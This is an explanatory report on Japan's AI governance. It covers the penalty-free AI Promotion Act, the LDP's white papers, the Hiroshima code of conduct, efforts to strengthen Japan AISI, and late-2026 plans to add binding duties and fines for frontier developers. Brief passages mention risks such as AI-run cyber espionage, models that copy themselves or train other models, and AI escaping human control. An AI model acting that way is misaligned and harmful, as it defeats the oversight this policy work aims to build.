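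Some of the duties missing from the act have counterparts in nonbinding guidelines. The AI Guidelines for Business already contained extra requirements for advanced models, largely in line with the Hiroshima process, as the Atsumi & Sakai institute noted. The headquarters adopted separate guidelines under Article 13 in December 2025. A developer may follow both, but neither gives the state the power to inspect or penalize developers, as the 2024 draft would have done.

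### Are rules without penalties enough?

The government's case began with Japan's low use of AI. In the Cabinet Office's summary of the bill, officials compared Japan with other countries:

| | Japan | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2023 | $0.7 billion | $67.2 billion | $7.8 billion | not given |
| Individuals using generative AI | 9% | 46% | 56% | 35% |
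| Companies using generative AI at work | 47% | 85% | 84% | 73% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% |

Japan ranked 12th for private investment in AI, and the government wanted to make it the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Kiuchi (2025) repeated this goal in *日本の最新の科学技術政策* after the Act passed. On this view, penalties could discourage companies that were already hesitant about AI.

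But these figures do not show that regulation was holding Japan back. Japan had no general AI law when companies made those investments, so the lack of penalties had not been enough to attract money. Germans used generative AI much more than the Japanese did, even though the EU's AI Act was coming. Money, skills and computing power probably explain more of the gap.

The last two rows of the table are awkward for a law without penalties. The government cited public anxiety as a reason to legislate, and it could argue that a visible national law would reassure people. But someone who wants AI regulated may not find much comfort in guidance and advice. The survey question was broad, though. A person who thinks AI needs regulation may have deepfakes or privacy in mind, and may not support special duties for frontier developers.

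Some evidence suggests that businesses might have accepted binding rules for the riskiest AI systems. For a 2024 University of Tokyo working paper, Ryo Ogawa interviewed Japanese businesses and studied the public's views through group interviews and a survey. Businesses and the public broadly accepted that rules should become stricter as risks increase. This finding is also compatible with the study group's preference for judging systems by their actual risk.

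Hiroyuki Sanbe, one of the lawyers who helped with the 2023 white paper, questioned the assumption that regulation hinders technology. In a talk to a business association, *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応* (2023), he asked the audience to imagine that a company sold self-driving cars as they were then and one hit a pedestrian or cyclist. He also asked whether Japan should go its own way when the main democracies were moving towards similar AI laws. The day after the Cabinet submitted the 2025 bill, the Asahi Shimbun published an interview with him, which his law firm listed as *Is it true that AI regulations stifle technological innovation?* (2025). The main democracies have since diverged, but his argument about safety does not depend on what other countries do.

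Supporters of the Japanese approach reply that AI is already subject to binding law. A month before the study group's draft, Fujii and colleagues (2024) described how existing statutes on copyright, privacy, misinformation and competition could apply to AI. Kyoko Yoshinaga, a legal scholar at Keio University, added in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025) that firms engaged in high-speed algorithmic trading must register and manage their risks, and that traffic law sets conditions for highly automated driving. These laws cover many of the harms people encounter in daily life, but they do not replace the draft's rules on testing frontier models or protecting their weights, which would apply before anyone was harmed.

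Another reply is that soft law works unusually well in Japan. Mayu Terada of Hitotsubashi University made this point in *三部裕幸先生のご発表へのコメント*, a 2022 response to a talk by Sanbe. She said that official requests for restraint are so effective in Japan that guidelines have often functioned like hard law, and that stricter regulation could go too far. Yoshinaga explained that companies comply because they fear damage to their reputation, the loss of government support and tougher rules later, and because the leading firms often help to write the guidelines.

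This argument is convincing for large Japanese companies, but less so for a foreign developer with few customers or officials to please in Japan. Such a developer was one of the working group's two scenarios in 2024.

The government may also be able to pressure companies by publishing the names of those that misuse AI. The Japan News reported this as a power under the Act, but the Act's text does not mention naming companies, so officials would have to rely on Article 16's general wording about providing information and taking other measures. FPF thought such publicity could be a powerful deterrent because Japanese businesses value their reputations so highly. Officials would first need to know about the misuse, however. Habuka warned of a system in which companies that share information are criticized for what they disclose, while those that refuse escape scrutiny.

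South Korea took a middle course with its AI law, passed in December 2024. The law also promotes the industry, but it includes duties for "high-impact" systems and fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000), according to FPF. Although fines that small would have little effect on a frontier developer, the law shows that a government can promote AI and impose enforceable duties in the same statute.

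Japan can still add such duties. Article 10 of its Act requires the state to take the legislative measures needed to carry out its AI policy, and White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* pointed out that this leaves room for more specific laws. The government must also review how the Act is working, and it promised in the second AI Basic Plan, of July 2026, to do so actively and continuously. The LDP's 2026 white paper proposed moving the debate from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust".

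## What do Shiozaki and his party say about frontier risk and safety institutes?

Shiozaki has said little in public about the dangers of advanced AI, but his party has said much more. Since 2023 its focus has shifted from false information towards cyberattacks and models that behave unexpectedly. The party's main response was to strengthen Japan AISI, the public institute that evaluates AI safety, but the institute can test only what developers agree to show it. By November 2026 the government, which Shiozaki had joined, was planning to make some of that cooperation compulsory.

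### Shiozaki's own statements

By October 2026 Shiozaki was a state minister at the Cabinet Office, one rank below a full minister. The McCain Institute lists him in a party post in Diet affairs, which he presumably held earlier. On 28 October he opened the first meeting of a government working group on AI law. According to the official minutes, quoted by the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), he said the government would review the whole legal framework, including the AI Promotion Act, and that a "flat" debate about tightening or loosening rules was no longer adequate.

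This is almost the slogan of the party's 2026 white paper, which Shiozaki had helped compile. He spoke to the working group again on 27 November, when officials outlined a bill to add penalties to the Act. Jiji Press's report on the meeting, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), includes a photograph of him there but does not quote him.

His earlier reported remarks are more about policy than danger. The summary that nishio posted of his 2023 conference talk includes none of his views on the risks. According to Kwaak, he told reporters in January 2026 that he expected a mix of Japanese and foreign models, framed by regulation. None of these remarks covers false information, crime, national security or loss of human control, so they don't show which of the four worries him most. His support for a review suggests that he considers the present law too weak for some risks, although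 by then he was speaking for the government.

### How the party's concerns changed

The LDP's record is fuller. The Japanese summary of its first white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), listed two risks of language models: "plausible lies" in their answers and the spread of sophisticated fakes. The longer March draft also covered crime and security. The table compares the party's early concerns with those in its 2026 white paper and in government plans from July to November 2026.

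| Danger | LDP, 2023 | LDP, May 2026 | Government, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Plausible errors, fakes, election meddling | Deepfakes | Tools to identify AI-made content |
| Crime and cyberattack | Cyberattacks among many listed harms | Large autonomous attacks on infrastructure and banks | Duty on advanced AI providers to prevent attacks |
| National security | Military use, leaks, spying through imported products | Malfunctions of AI agents that affect security | Terrorism using chemical, biological or nuclear materials |
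| Loss of human control | Not listed | Audits and containment of very powerful models | Unexpected behaviour that causes serious harm |

Cyberattacks became a higher priority because of two announcements by the American developer Anthropic. In November 2025 the company said it had stopped a large espionage operation in which AI carried out most of the attack. The following April it announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Sudo (2026) wrote in the Nikkei column *AI「アラート地獄」に落ちるな* that Anthropic had reported thousands of serious flaws and limited access to the model. Mozilla, one of the organisations given access, used it to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. The Liberal Democratic Party concluded that stronger cyber defence had become a precondition for its whole AI strategy.

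The party has said less about models that pursue their own aims. In the 2026 white paper, it came closest when it asked the communications ministry to lead international talks on when to audit models that could threaten society and how to contain them if they did. This request appears in a passage on progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had briefed the subcommittee on AGI in March. The party did not say who would carry out the audits or what containment would involve.

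The Diet committees' 2025 resolutions called for alignment research but did not specify a budget or a responsible body. The upper-house committee put its request in the same item as a demand that AI never harm human dignity. In the next item, it told the government to consider the benefits of wider AI use as well as ways of minimising risk. The LDP did not mention alignment research when it proposed a larger role for Japan AISI that December. It wanted the institute to evaluate models, which can reveal dangerous behaviour but not how to train a model without it.

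### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan's main international contribution on frontier AI began in May 2023, when G7 leaders agreed at their Hiroshima summit to start a process on generative AI. By December they had endorsed eleven guiding principles for organisations developing the most advanced systems, and a code of conduct that explains each in more detail.

The first three principles cover testing before and after release, monitoring for misuse after release, and publishing a system's capabilities and limits. Developers should also share information about incidents, publish their risk management policies, and protect their models with strong security. The remaining five cover labels for AI-made content, safety research, work on global problems such as climate and health, technical standards, and safeguards for personal data and intellectual property. The code's examples of risk include help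 with making weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The code was therefore more specific about loss of control than the LDP's white paper of the same year.

The OECD opened a reporting scheme in February 2025 to make it easier to see who was following the voluntary code. Developers answer a common set of questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to take part, as did Japanese companies including NTT, NEC, SoftBank and Preferred Networks. Outsiders can compare the answers, but companies face no penalty for leaving something out. The LDP's 2024 draft law would have turned much of the code into enforceable duties.

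The party thought that principles were only a beginning. In an urgent proposal on AI safety, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), issued on 14 December, its digital headquarters praised the government's progress but wrote that the world was already looking beyond rule-making. It pointed to Britain's AI summit, the new British and American safety institutes, and guidelines on secure AI development from agencies in 18 countries. Japan had led the negotiation of the code but did not yet have its own institute to test whether a model was safe.

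### Japan AISI and the proposal of December 2025

The government opened Japan AISI in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an existing public body. The institute has no separate legal status. Its director, Akiko Murakami, attended a government AI panel in April 2026 as an official of that agency, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. The institute had been working for more than a year when the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act. The party wrote in 2026 that the Act had given the institute a legal footing, but in November 2026 officials were still planning to define a larger role for it in law.

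Murakami and Cabinet Office officials briefed the party's AI and web3 Subcommittee on 26 November 2025. The subcommittee discussed a draft proposal on 17 December and issued it two days later as *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025).

The party set Japan AISI two main goals. The first was for developers around the world to commission it to evaluate frontier models before announcing or releasing them. The institute would at first work with other public bodies and private companies, and later do the technical work itself. The party also wanted it to sign cooperation agreements with the leading developers. The second goal was to evaluate AI's cyber abilities with foreign institutes, as both attackers and defenders began to use AI.

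To meet these goals, the party asked the government to take Britain's institute as its benchmark and made five requests:

- Increase the staff from 30 to 60 as a first step, using the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025.
- Have every ministry send staff to the institute, with several from each ministry involved in digital policy.
- Let the institute hire experts from Japan and abroad at salaries above civil-service rates.
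- Make the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for the institute, with steady funding from it and METI.
- Consider hosting an AI summit in Japan soon.

The proposal names no individual authors. Shiozaki was secretary-general of the subcommittee when it published its white paper five months later. If he already held the post in December, he probably helped organise the proposal, but there is no direct evidence that he wrote any of it.

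Britain's institute is an example of what the party had in mind. Sudo reported that on 30 April 2026 it published results showing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had roughly the same cyber ability as Mythos. A government can learn from such a finding that a danger it associated with one restricted model now exists in another company's model. But the British institute began without legal power to demand access to models. If Japan copied its size and skills, Japan's tests would improve, but developers could still refuse to take part.

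Progress has been mixed. In May 2026 the party repeated its requests for more staff, higher pay and secure funding, which suggests much of the work remained undone. It also set the summit for fiscal 2028, later than "soon" might imply. In July the government said it had strengthened the institute, but it still promised to "fundamentally strengthen" it.

### Rules, technical checks and literacy

In the governance chapter of its 2026 white paper, the Liberal Democratic Party presented the institute as part of a broader plan to build trust through rules, technical checks such as model evaluations and audits, and better public understanding of AI. The party argued that choosing between more and less regulation could not make powerful AI safe.

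The party went further on rules than its slogan suggests. It wrote that Japan could no longer wait for a serious accident before legislating, and that the Diet should keep reviewing and updating binding law. It asked the Cabinet Office to examine penalties for companies that acted in bad faith and ignored requests under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, which covers investigations and guidance. It gave almost the same reason as in the 2024 draft, that Japan should not know less than the United States, Europe or China in an emergency. It also returned to the draft's idea of requiring operators of especially important AI to report on safety.

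Technical checks matter to Japan because many of the robots and specialised applications that the party favours would depend on foreign models. The people running a Japanese factory may understand their robots well but know little about the model that controls them. The party acknowledged that ensuring the safety of these models was a challenge.

The party gave much of the practical work to the National Cybersecurity Office, which was to check government systems and critical infrastructure for weaknesses without waiting for a new cyber law to take effect. The office was also to study AI developers' published safety documents and share its conclusions within the government. The party proposed joint exercises for financial companies based on AI-driven attacks. It also wanted more teaching about AI in schools and more places where people could seek advice after being harmed.

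Two months later the government adopted a similar approach in the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). The plan divided the response into institutions, technology and the management of organisations, which included literacy. The government promised to use Article 16 more quickly while it continued to review the AI Promotion Act. Japan AISI would evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, and the government would create a way to use the results to change guidelines and ministries' work. A separate cybersecurity package, Project YATA-Shield, included warnings to operators of critical infrastructure and the use of frontier AI to search for flaws in government systems.

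The plan promised evaluations but left Japan AISI's powers unclear. It did not specify how the institute would obtain a model from an unwilling developer.

### Can Japan make developers cooperate?

The government soon had evidence that voluntary cooperation was not enough. Officials wrote in an outline of 18 November that some companies had refused to cooperate with inquiries under Article 16, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). The officials did not name the companies or describe the inquiries, so the refusals may not have involved frontier safety. But the refusals still undermine the argument that official requests in Japan work almost like law.

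Members of the working group had found other weaknesses at their first meeting. Because Article 16 covers violations that have already happened, it was unclear whether officials could demand a report when harm was only likely. Laws for particular industries mostly govern how people use AI, which leaves a gap while a company is developing and testing a model, the stage when the party wants Japan AISI to examine it. Three of the group's seven members, Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura, had helped write the 2024 draft law.

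The government now plans to require providers of advanced AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. Officials could demand information, recommend action and issue orders. They described the penalties as "indirect", meaning a company would be punished for ignoring a demand or order, but not simply for having poor safeguards. ITHome's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026) cites a report by the Kyodo news agency that the changes were partly a response to the threat of AI escaping control. The size of the penalties is less certain, but Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reported fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) for companies and prison terms of up to a year for individuals.

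Developers disagreed about how far the rules should go. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the working group that voluntary action was insufficient. It supported binding rules for frontier developers only, including a risk report every six months. The company wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy several countries, and asked Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima process towards the legal duty. Google opposed duties before release and wanted incident reports limited mainly to serious harm that had occurred in Japan.

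Google's position would make it hard for Japan AISI to insist on testing a model before its public release. Anthropic's position would avoid repeated tests but could leave Japan relying on another country's judgement. Japan would still need its own experts to check that judgement.

Japan has some leverage over foreign developers because they want Japanese customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the company's plans for Japan to the LDP in October 2025. In the longer term, the party is relying on Japan's strength in chip equipment and materials, but that gives the country more influence over governments and chip makers than over a model developer that refuses a test. Shiozaki's view that Japanese models should complement foreign ones also limits Japan's leverage, because a threat to exclude GPT or Claude would hurt the Japanese companies that build on them.

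A ¥100 million fine would also give the government limited leverage, because it would be small for a leading developer. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The threat of prison may concern managers in Tokyo more than the executives in California who decide when to release a model.

SB Intuitions, a Japanese AI developer, warned that rules that did not cover foreign providers would put the burden on companies in Japan. In response, officials proposed covering any foreign service with a certain level of use in the country. That would probably include ChatGPT and Claude, but it could miss a model like Mythos when its developer restricts access. It could also miss an openly released model that attackers run on their own computers, and the working group has not yet decided how to regulate such a model when its developer is unknown.
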